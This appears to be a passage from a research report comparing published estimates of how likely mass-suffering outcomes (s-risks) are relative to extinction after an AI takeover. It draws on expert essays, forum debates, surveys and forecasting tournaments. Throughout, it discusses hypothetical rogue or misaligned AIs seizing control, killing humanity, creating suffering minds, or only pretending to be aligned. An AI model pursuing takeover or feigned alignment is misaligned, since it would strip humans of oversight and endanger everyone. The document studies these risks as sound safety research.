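Perry also asked whether anyone could formally set out the conditions that lead to each kind of catastrophe and compare how easily they might arise. Sotala knew of no such analysis for s-risks or for extinction as a whole. The closest work he could mention was by the risk researcher Seth Baum, who had used fault trees to study nuclear war and catastrophes from unaligned AI. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it, so an analyst can estimate the likelihood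 of each event separately.

Comparing extinction with suffering in this way would require a tree for each, with allowance for the branches they share, since an AI that killed everyone might also create suffering minds. No such comparison seems to have appeared since. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a broad survey of dangers from AI, still draws on s-risk texts from 2016, 2017 and 2023. It discusses how s-risks might happen but not how likely they are.

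### A change of mind, or a narrower claim?

In his 2023 guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than dangers such as human extinction. He made none of the 2017 claims, and his statement differs from them in several ways, so it isn't necessarily a retreat from them.

The most important difference is that DiGiovanni compares only the worst s-risks with extinction. One premise of his guide is that a few extreme futures could contain many times more suffering than a typical one, and that altruists should concentrate on those. For example, someone might give a 20% chance to s-risks of all kinds, a 1% chance to the very worst of them, and a 30% chance to extinction. That person could agree with Daniel that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction, and with DiGiovanni that the worst ones are much less likely.

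DiGiovanni also compares s-risks with extinction from any cause, while Daniel considered only extinction from AI. DiGiovanni uses Althaus and Gloor's stricter, relative definition of an s-risk.

However, DiGiovanni's guide also gives two reasons to expect s-risks in general, not just the worst cases, to be very improbable. There is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But he says that technological progress could both open up space and make powerful agents more able to cause suffering, if they had some incentive to do so. He acknowledges in a footnote that "a case has not been presented for s-risks being highly probable". He aims to show that they are not so improbable that people should ignore them.

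The guide acknowledges comments from Althaus, Baumann and Gloor, and the Center on Long-Term Risk presents it in the same introductory series as the 2016 essay. This does not prove that they all agree, but the centre evidently saw no need to withdraw the older essay. The guide's wording fits a narrower claim better than a change of mind. The centre's more recent introduction also seems to claim less about probability than its earlier ones did.

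### Tomasik's numbers

The most detailed figures come from Brian Tomasik, whose essays helped start the field. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he judged that space colonisation was more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guided it. He also thought it far from clear that human values would guide it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014, last updated 2019) compares a typical rogue AI with an AI that follows human values. It scores each source of suffering in arbitrary units and describes the scores as "made-up". Higher numbers below mean more suffering, and the totals are sums of the paper's scores.

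| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and other subordinate minds | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Projects that humans would consider crazy or extreme | About 10 | No score |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | No score | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | No score | 15 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | No score | 3.2 |
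| Unforeseen ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | No score | −50 |
| Total | 210 | About 228 |

The totals are almost equal, and Tomasik says that the analysis has "huge error bars". Nearly half of the rogue AI's score (100 of 210) comes from the possibility of it somehow changing physics to create more of everything. If its goal were to minimise something, it might shrink the universe instead, and Tomasik suggests replacing the 100 with a benefit of perhaps 50, which would lower the total to 60.

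These scores measure expected suffering, which combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. A score of 100 could represent a near-certainty of moderate suffering or a tiny chance of something far worse, so the scores can't be converted into probabilities. They do show that Tomasik treats large amounts of suffering as a normal consequence of a takeover. He also assumes that a rogue AI would probably kill all biological life, so in his view extinction and mass suffering would usually happen together.

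Tomasik has also published probabilities, but for other questions. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he gives a 72% chance that human-inspired colonisation of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. That estimate doesn't count happiness. He puts the chance that colonisation would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, at slightly below 50%.

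Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, answered the same set of questions. The original question was whether colonisation would cause "net suffering", and his answer depended heavily on what that phrase meant. He gave a 1% chance that there would be more suffering than happiness and a 99% chance that the amount of suffering would increase.

The two also disagree about AI. *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, where Tomasik lists statements from most to least probable, includes the statement that human-controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. It comes just below an entry at 52%. Stafforini gives the same statement only 5% in *My beliefs, updated*, because he expects uncontrolled AGI to lead to no suffering, while humans in control would cause at least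 some. Both doubt that human control would reduce suffering, but Tomasik pictures a rogue AI filling space with minds that can suffer, while Stafforini thinks it would probably leave no such minds.

### Baumann, Vinding and later work

Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, the fullest introduction to the field, concentrates on s-risks that he considers realistic and avoidable. Rozas writes in *Review of the book* (2023) that Baumann argues from the premise that the risks are "not negligible" and that present actions can affect them. That premise is weaker than the claims of 2017. A 1% chance of suffering on this scale is not negligible, but it would still be far below most published estimates of the chance of extinction after a takeover.

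Vinding and Baumann have both written about risk factors, the conditions that make many s-risks more likely or more severe. A doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise get. Similarly, focusing on risk factors gives Vinding and Baumann little reason to estimate the chance of any particular outcome.

A more recent essay, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, suggests that the worst s-risks would plausibly occur where several risk factors coincide and make each other worse. This would help explain why DiGiovanni considers the worst cases so unlikely. If three independent factors each had a 20% chance of being present, all three would coincide less than 1% of the time. Factors that tend to cause one another, as war and political extremism can, would coincide more often.

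### Why low odds do not settle the matter

None of these researchers' arguments requires s-risks to be as likely as extinction. Suppose an s-risk has a 2% chance and extinction a 40% chance, and someone considers the s-risk a thousand times as bad. The expected harm from the s-risk is then fifty times as great. People with suffering-focused ethics, who give special priority to preventing suffering, often make roughly this kind of comparison. Those who expect a wonderful future if humanity survives will consider extinction much worse, and DiGiovanni accepts that, for them, the low odds of s-risks weaken the case for working on them. Some philosophers also think it irrational to let very small probabilities dominate a decision, however bad the outcome.

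In his talk, Daniel argues that being the worst risks isn't enough to make s-risks the top priority, since there would be no point in working on a risk that had no chance of happening or that nobody could reduce. As far as he knew, his institute was the only effective altruist organisation explicitly focused on s-risks in 2017. When few people work on a problem, some of the easiest ways to make progress are probably still available. Althaus and Gloor add that avoiding terrible futures may be easier than creating a very good one, which requires getting almost everything right. These are reasons to work on s-risks, but they aren't evidence of how likely s-risks are.

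People who thought s-risks far-fetched would seldom have joined the field, so its members probably give higher estimates than equally informed outsiders would. Doing the research could also raise their estimates. Gloor wrote in 2023 that he and others took up s-risks because of how bad they could be, not because they seemed particularly likely. He also warned that researchers who deliberately look for ways a disaster could happen may come to overrate its likelihood. Someone who has spent years listing ways mass suffering could happen probably hasn't listed as many ways an AI could take over without causing it.

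Althaus and Gloor argue that most people are biased in the other direction, because they tend to be too optimistic about the future, avoid thinking about horrifying possibilities, and find it more inspiring to work towards a utopia than to prevent a dystopia. This may well explain why so few people study s-risks, but it is less helpful for judging the estimates of those who do, since they have already overcome the reluctance to think about the subject.

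The field's published judgments are less alarming than we would expect if selection bias had badly distorted them. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, and Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering. Tomasik gave only a 58% chance that the Foundational Research Institute, which published his essays, would reduce suffering in the far future.

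## What figures have other AI safety and longtermist researchers given?

In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks are about a hundred times less likely than existential risks. Other AI safety and longtermist writers have mostly given their judgments in words. They tend to think outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, but they usually mean the future in general, not what an AI would do after taking over.

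### A hundred times less likely

Christiano gave his figure in a comment on LessWrong, where Sotala had posted a link to Daniel's talk. The commenter cousin_it had argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk "while not being a million times more improbable", and asked why everyone shouldn't focus on s-risks from then on.

Christiano agreed that anyone who accepts the million-to-one ratio should worry mainly about s-risks, but he rejected the ratio. He also guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the available ways of reducing them are perhaps 10 times less effective. By those guesses, an s-risk would have to be 1,000 times as bad as an existential catastrophe for work on the two to be equally valuable. But he thought research to understand s-risks better probably deserved some resources, even from people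 who don't give suffering special priority.

He did not explain how he arrived at 100. His opponent, cousin_it, agreed elsewhere in the thread that s-risks were much less likely than existential risks, but thought it was a mistake to conclude that people could ignore them.

Another commenter did address likelihood, and thought Daniel had not shown that s-risks were nearly as likely as existential risks. The commenter considered conflict the most plausible cause of an s-risk, but thought a rapid leap to superintelligence would probably leave a single AI in charge with nobody to fight. Sotala found that plausible but not obvious. He pointed out that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees, yet still formed a civilisation with many competing powers.

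Christiano's figure may cover fewer outcomes than Daniel had in mind. Christiano doubted that most of the scenarios discussed would lead to "optimized suffering", in which someone uses resources to produce as much suffering as possible. The only exceptions that made sense to him were conflict and other, unspecified scenarios. He also said that even people who care only about suffering should disregard any other kind, presumably because optimised suffering would be so much worse. Daniel's definition also includes suffering that arises as a by-product. Someone could therefore agree that optimised suffering is a hundred times less likely than an existential catastrophe and still think that by-product suffering is nearly as likely as such a catastrophe.

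### Why he rejected the million-to-one ratio

Christiano objected to the ratio over how to average when one is unsure how good or bad the future could be. cousin_it thought suffering is easier to create than anything people value highly, because pain alone is enough for suffering, while what people value highly has many ingredients. Christiano saw a good chance, "say > 25%", that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. The example below uses his 25%, but its other numbers are invented. It counts the harm from extinction as the loss of whatever good future would otherwise have happened.

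| Possibility | Harm from an s-risk | Harm from extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good things are much harder to produce (75%) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Good things are just as easy to produce (25%) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Average | 1,000,000 | About 250,000 | 750,000 |

Someone choosing what to work on should compare the average harms, and a million is only four times 250,000. Averaging the two ratios instead gives 750,000, which seems to support a focus on s-risks. At a ratio of four, Christiano's other guesses make work on s-risks 250 times less valuable than work on existential risks, while at a ratio of a million they make it a thousand times more valuable.

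The calculation depends on measuring both possibilities in the same units. That is reasonable when the uncertainty is factual, as it is here, because a given amount of pain is equally bad whether or not happiness is easy to produce. It is harder to justify when people are unsure how much suffering matters morally compared with happiness. If the harm from extinction were fixed at 1 in both rows, the average harm from an s-risk would be about 750,000, and the ratio would again be huge.

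Carl Shulman, whose writing Christiano had cited, joined the discussion to argue that producing pleasure could take as few resources as producing pain. He accepted that with current technology it is easier to torture someone than to make them equally happy. He argued that natural selection favored animals whose pleasure was hard to trigger artificially, because animals would seek out any shortcut to pleasure but don't look for shortcuts to pain. With fine control over a nervous system or a digital mind, he expected it would be possible to create pleasures so intense that people would accept a second of the worst pain for each second of them.

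cousin_it agreed that such minds could exist but doubted that people today would care enough about them to give them the universe. So the two sides differed over what makes a future good. Someone who agrees with Shulman will see extinction as an enormous loss, whereas someone who values only more complicated human goods may keep a very high ratio. Neither answer changes the probability of an s-risk.

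Gloor took a more moderate view in the thread than cousin_it. He was confident that s-risks should come first only for people who think reducing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness. He expected more futures to be optimised for good outcomes than for bad ones. He also expected most of the suffering in failed attempts at alignment to be accidental and far from the worst possible.

### One tenth as likely

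A smaller gap appears in a 2023 discussion started by Dawn Drescher, who works on funding for AI safety projects. Drescher had heard others argue that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as extinction and therefore not a priority. Drescher's *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* asked why so few people in AI safety and effective altruism prioritize s-risks from AI. The argument was one version of an answer Drescher posted for readers to vote on, that s-risks are too unlikely.

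Drescher didn't say who held this view and neither defended the number nor tried to correct it, but replied that it makes little difference. Leaving probability aside, Drescher rated work on s-risks 10^12 times as valuable as other work on existential risk, so a tenfold difference in likelihood was not decisive. The 10^12 factor partly reflects Drescher's personal judgment that one second of extreme suffering is worth accepting only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million. Christiano's point about averaging applies here too, since a modest chance that good futures matter just as much would greatly reduce such a factor.

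Drescher's own estimate, also in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, is a 0.1–10% chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, with extinction "somewhat more likely". Drescher started from a 90% chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several AIs become very powerful at around the same time, and guessed that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as such a takeoff, because one failure to coordinate could be enough to start a war. Multiplying these figures gives 0.9–9%. The top of that range is close to the published 10%, but the published bottom of 0.1% is nine times lower than the calculated one.

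In the same discussion, Drescher called it a wild guess that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff. This is the upper end of the estimate above, and it differs from the "one tenth" in the objection because it isn't a comparison with extinction. A commenter thought it felt high and asked for the reasoning, arguing that if the AIs were all misaligned, threats of torture would be useless because an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't care who suffers. Drescher answered that the danger comes from AIs that are almost aligned, or merely seem to be, and that GPT-4 already sounded "pretty aligned".

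That answer makes the estimate hard to apply to an AI takeover. In other comments, Drescher agreed that hell is "quite unlikely" if developers fail to give AIs anything resembling human values, except for AIs that only pretend to have them. Drescher was also less worried about a takeoff with a single dominant AI, reasoning that a conflict needs at least two sides and humans are too weak to be one of them. Drescher would presumably give a lower figure than 0.1–10% for the takeover that many AI safety researchers picture, with one thoroughly alien AI in control.

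Drescher's threshold for suffering is also much lower than Christiano's. Drescher was thinking of outcomes that would meet one of the two lower grades in Sotala and Gloor's scheme, while Christiano was interested in suffering that someone had optimised. Their published estimates could therefore be very different even if they agreed about every scenario.

### A direct question about the odds

Another LessWrong user asked how likely s-risks are compared with extinction from unaligned AI. The user wanted to know whether most experts think extinction is far more likely, whether anyone had published rough probabilities, and whether researchers disagree, and said a qualitative argument would be enough.

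The reply gave no number. It described a common attitude, though not a consensus, that s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. When researchers pictured an AI as a machine that maximises some fixed goal, an s-risk seemed to require an accident that made the AI care a great deal about humans but want the worst for them. On that view, the countless other alignment failures would simply kill people.

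The person replying thought that s-risks can happen in more ways than this picture allows, and was most worried about a superintelligence that obeys a sadistic human. According to some theories, sociopaths are overrepresented among powerful people. Sociopathy doesn't make someone a sadist, but it weakens the empathy that usually restrains sadism. The original asker then asked for just an order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

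This worry is about people misusing an obedient AI, not about AI takeover. One commenter who replied to Drescher on the Effective Altruism Forum saw no realistic way for an AI to want suffering and thought it unlikely to cause much by accident, but considered it likely that human sadists would torture digital minds for fun.

### 80,000 Hours, Ord and MacAskill

80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, published a profile of s-risks by Benjamin Hilton in 2022. The best guess in the profile is that futures worse than human extinction are very unlikely, with a probability "much lower" than that of extinction. This is partly why 80,000 Hours concentrates on extinction. Hilton also writes that s-risk research is too neglected for anyone to be sure, with fewer than 50 people worldwide working on it explicitly.

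The same profile considers some future suffering very likely, and says there could be vastly more of it than Earth has seen so far because many more individuals may be living a variety of lives. A good part of that suffering could count as an s-risk under Sotala and Gloor's broader definition. The low estimate applies only to futures so bad that extinction would be better.

Hilton's reasons concern the future as a whole. He suggests that people may have strong incentives to prevent mass suffering and that agents generally seek happiness and avoid pain. His reasons for worry are the possible settlement of space, the growing power of technology, and precedents such as slavery and factory farming. He mentions AI takeover in a footnote, which describes an AI that causes human extinction, keeps developing technology, and harms animals or digital minds. The reassuring arguments are weaker in that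 case, because the humans with an incentive to prevent suffering would be gone. 80,000 Hours still listed s-risks as an "emerging priority" in 2026, while loss of control over AI was one of its core problems.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of various risks will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude" and are not precise. They can't be used to compare the likelihood of mass suffering with that of extinction, because he sorts catastrophes by cause and an existential catastrophe can take either form.

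William MacAskill, another philosopher, came closer to the question in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compared the best possible future with the worst. He thought the badness of the worst would outweigh the goodness of the best, but that the worst was much less likely. He reasoned that people use resources to get things they want, for themselves or for others, which easily explains how a very good future might come about. Bad outcomes, he thought, are mostly side effects, since few people want suffering for its own sake.

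One reader objected that this leaves out everything between the two extremes. When nobody steers events towards either extreme, evolution produces animals whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness, and an expanding civilisation could spread such lives. MacAskill had acknowledged that comparing the extremes was a simplification.

His argument assumes that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't directly cover an AI takeover, and only half of it would still apply. An AI might also have no wish for anyone to suffer, which would make the very worst future unlikely. But an AI with no interest in anyone's happiness would have no reason to create a very good future, so there might be nothing to offset the suffering it caused as a side effect.

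In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill writes that s-risks might be the top priority for people with certain values and views about what can be done. He suspects that working to make good futures better is usually more valuable. His draft work gives bad things, such as suffering, about four to ten times as much weight as good things, such as happiness, but he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. This compares suffering with lost happiness, not with extinction.

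MacAskill also groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction as futures of roughly zero value. This simplification suits his purpose of comparing survival with flourishing, but it doesn't distinguish an AI that leaves an empty universe from one that fills it with misery. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10%, depending on the exact definition. He also noted that people might be able to raise the chance of things going really well after a takeover, so he doesn't think all takeovers would be equally bad. He gave no figure for the chance of things going terribly. His numbers don't represent Forethought as a whole, since he describes his colleagues as disagreeing about takeover risk and about whether his approach in *Better Futures* is right.

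### Putting the ratios on one scale

Combining these ratios with Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover shows how much they differ. The last column also assumes a 10% chance of takeover, the top of MacAskill's range.

| Mass suffering compared with extinction | Source of the ratio | Mass suffering, given a takeover | Takeover that leads to mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
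| Equally likely | Sotala and Gloor's "comparable" | 25% | 2.5% |
| A tenth as likely | The objection that Drescher reported | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| A hundredth as likely | Christiano's guess | 0.25% | 0.025% |

None of these authors has endorsed the resulting percentages. The table uses the single label "mass suffering", although Sotala and Gloor include futures in which most people thrive and Christiano may have meant only optimised suffering. This difference in definition could explain part of the hundredfold spread between the rows.

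It also takes ratios that cover every cause and applies them to takeover alone. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, including 8 percentage points from AI takeover, and the chance of an s-risk is 0.1%. If every s-risk came from a takeover, the ratio of s-risk to extinction within takeovers would be 1 to 80, close to the overall 1 to 100. If cruel humans were instead responsible for four-fifths of the s-risks, the ratio would be 1 to 400, and the 0.25% in the bottom row would fall to about 0.06%.

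Christiano's row has a further problem, because he compared s-risks with existential risks, not with extinction. By the usual definition, an AI takeover that permanently removes humanity from power is an existential catastrophe even if no one dies. The probability of existential catastrophe given such a takeover is therefore 100%, and a hundredth of that is 1%, four times the figure in the table.

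Finally, the table pairs each ratio with an extinction estimate that the ratio's author may not share. For example, someone who thinks a takeover has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that mass suffering is a hundred times less likely, would put the chance of mass suffering after a takeover at 0.9%. Replacing their 90% with Greenblatt's 25% lowers that to 0.25%, even though their evidence about suffering hasn't changed.

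Christiano gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, which is close to the usual meaning of an existential catastrophe. Applying his ratio of 1 to 100 gives about 0.5%. This avoids mixing different authors' numbers, though the ratio is six years older than his other estimates. The result covers all causes, like Drescher's 0.1–10%, and falls near the bottom of that range.

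## Have surveys and forecasting tournaments asked about suffering?

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people how likely AI is to make human life miserable by 2100 without wiping out humanity. The half who were more worried about AI gave a median estimate of 1% for AI doing this without human direction, compared with 12% for AI deliberately causing extinction. Most larger surveys ask only about deaths or group all terrible outcomes together, so respondents couldn't give a separate estimate for mass suffering.

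### A direct question about well-being

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that brought together two groups of 11 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The "concerned" group were experts on AI risk. The "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term politics and economics. The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other.

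The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for a million years. By the end, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. A future in which billions of people lived in torment would not have met this definition if the economy stayed above $1 trillion a year.

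One participant suggested also asking about a wider range of outcomes. The table gives the median answers for the bad ones.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| The population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
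| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because humans misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The last row comes closest to describing suffering after an AI takeover. Its full wording covers cases "primarily due to AI lowering well-being without intentional direction from humans", including misalignment, accidents and side effects. This would also include an AI that tormented people on purpose, provided no human had told it to.

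If we add up each group's medians for extinction caused by AI without human direction, extinction comes out about 15 times as likely as a collapse in well-being for the concerned group, while the collapse comes out more than 80 times as likely as extinction for the sceptics. The sceptics also gave the collapse a higher probability than the concerned group did, although they thought AI was much less dangerous overall.

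One reason may be that the outcomes exclude each other, so someone who expects a hostile AI to kill everyone can assign little probability to futures in which people survive and are miserable. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill every human quickly, so people usually survived in the bad futures they envisaged.

The threshold of 4 out of 10 is much milder than torment. The Institute applied it to the median country's average score in the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. That country was Bolivia in 2020–2022, with a score of about 5.7, and several countries already average below 4. Someone who expected AI to leave most people poor and discouraged, but still glad to be alive, would have included that future in the last row. The concerned group's 1% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess for the chance of an outcome worse than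 death for most living people.

It isn't an upper limit for suffering of every kind, because the measure ignores animals and digital minds. The measure also uses the median country, so an AI could torment the people of many countries without bringing the score below 4. If an AI killed 60% of humanity and tortured the rest, the outcome would belong in the row for population loss. The figures are not conditional on a takeover, and they come from very few people. The Institute discarded one sceptic's answers about well-being because of a mistake in the question.

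The Institute also asked how likely it was that at least one of the six outcomes in the table would happen. The median estimates were 35% for the concerned group and 7.6% for the sceptics by 2100, and 40% and 30% over the next thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues take the narrower gap as evidence that the disagreement shrinks when people consider a longer period and more kinds of harm. But the two groups may have had different harms in mind. In the estimates for 2100, the two well-being outcomes make up about 6.5 of the sceptics' 7.6 percentage points, whereas extinction is the largest part of the concerned group's total. The thousand-year question didn't separate the outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the sceptics' 30% is misery.

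### "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

AI Impacts asked participants to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 5% for the worst category in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Another team asked 524 researchers about the same categories in 2019 and got a median of 2% for the worst category.

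Extinction is only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a researcher who expected mass suffering could include it in that category. The results don't show how many did. The question also asks about the overall effect on humanity, so it's unclear how to classify an outcome in which AI treated people well but created vast numbers of suffering digital minds.

Each participant also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% for a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and 5% for the other two. Because these answers are close to the 5% for "extremely bad", Grace and colleagues tentatively suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes participants imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. They may be right, but we can infer little from this about how much suffering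 participants expected, because an AI that kept people in permanent torment would also have disempowered them.

Subtracting one answer from the other doesn't isolate suffering either. The most general version of the extinction question had a mean of 16.2%, higher than the 9% for *all* extremely bad outcomes, so the remainder would be negative. One reason may be that some researchers don't regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. People may also assign an outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five categories than when they are asked about that outcome alone.

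Most participants had probably not thought much about which catastrophe they meant, or carefully compared extinction with suffering. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole group, which is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not inflate the result.

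In another part of the 2023 survey, 1,345 participants rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. None was about mass suffering. The closest was authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which 73% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Participants could also add their own scenario, and 115 did. AI Impacts wrote in the *FAQ* that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon".

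Other surveys use equally broad categories. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts gave about a one in three chance that the development of superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who expected mass suffering could agree, because the statement describes how bad the catastrophe would be without specifying a number of deaths. But the result doesn't show how probable the researchers thought such a catastrophe was.

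*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the AI Impacts wording to survey the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap between them and AI researchers. As in the AI Impacts surveys, their answers combine extinction with disempowerment.

### Counting the dead

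Forecasting tournaments need questions with clear answers, which usually means counting deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Institute. The Institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

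Forecasters could not use either question to record an expectation of mass suffering without mass death. Both would resolve as "no" if an AI kept eight billion people alive in agony, and as "yes" if it killed all but 4,000 people, whether or not the survivors suffered.

The Institute wanted to pay forecasters for accuracy, but nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. A forecaster who cared only about the prize should therefore say 0%, whatever they believed. The Institute would also have had to wait until 2100 to pay anyone. For questions about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other forecasters' answers and earn more if those predictions are accurate.

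Scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts rewards them for understanding each other's opinions, which may or may not make them better at predicting AI. Forecasters with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, although that group included only five experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. They scored better mainly by predicting other superforecasters, so their advantage may not reflect better judgement about AI.

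None of these figures is conditional on a takeover. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. These answers come closer to estimating the probability of extinction given a takeover, but most of those forecasters probably expected humans to keep control in many of the futures they considered.

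The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress was rapid, and 2% if it was slow. The panel also forecast cybercrime, deaths and financial losses from smaller disasters, and democracies turning authoritarian. Authoritarian rule could cause great suffering, but it doesn't necessarily make people's lives worse than death.

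*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a looser threshold. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing special is done to reduce them. Mass suffering could also qualify as a catastrophe, but since a purely financial loss could too, we can infer almost nothing about suffering from these percentages.

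### Surveys of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers are more likely than most machine-learning researchers to have thought about different kinds of catastrophe. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, ac and jonasschuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide their probability for how it happened among five scenarios and an "other scenarios" option.

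The scenarios describe causes more than outcomes. In the first, a single hostile AI takes over the world and "causes the future to contain very little of what we value". In the second, several AIs that seek influence leave humans extinct or with no say over the future. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure but aren't what people want. The last two are a war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse of AI. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%.

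Someone who expected a hostile AI to torture people would naturally have chosen the first scenario, as would someone who expected it to kill them. We therefore can't tell from a high answer for that scenario which outcome the respondent had in mind.

"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described these scenarios in comments, but Clarke and colleagues published only a short version of the results, without the comments. S-risks probably didn't make up most of this category, because most of the scenarios in the comments had no public write-up, whereas s-risk researchers had been publishing theirs for years. Some recipients certainly knew about s-risks, though, since the survey went to the Center on Long-Term Risk among other organisations. Respondents were also unsure of all their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

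Michael Aird added the six medians to his public database of existential risk estimates. The catch-all category isn't an estimate of suffering, though people who take the figures from the database could mistake it for one.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

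This wording covers a future full of suffering, but also a wonderful future that could have been far better. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, complained that it could mean either a great future that falls short of its potential or one in which the world is destroyed or there is "very negative utility". The respondent had tried to give a number between the two readings, and would have given a lower one for the second reading alone. That second reading still combines extinction with suffering.

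### What could a prediction market pay out on?

Prediction markets have the same difficulty with extinction as tournaments, since no winner could collect. A market on researchers' opinions avoids this problem and is easy to settle. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a market on whether the median for "extremely bad" in the next AI Impacts survey will be above 5%. It had 49 traders and stood at 69%. That price is a forecast of what researchers will say, so a trader who is certain that AI is harmless could still bet on "yes".

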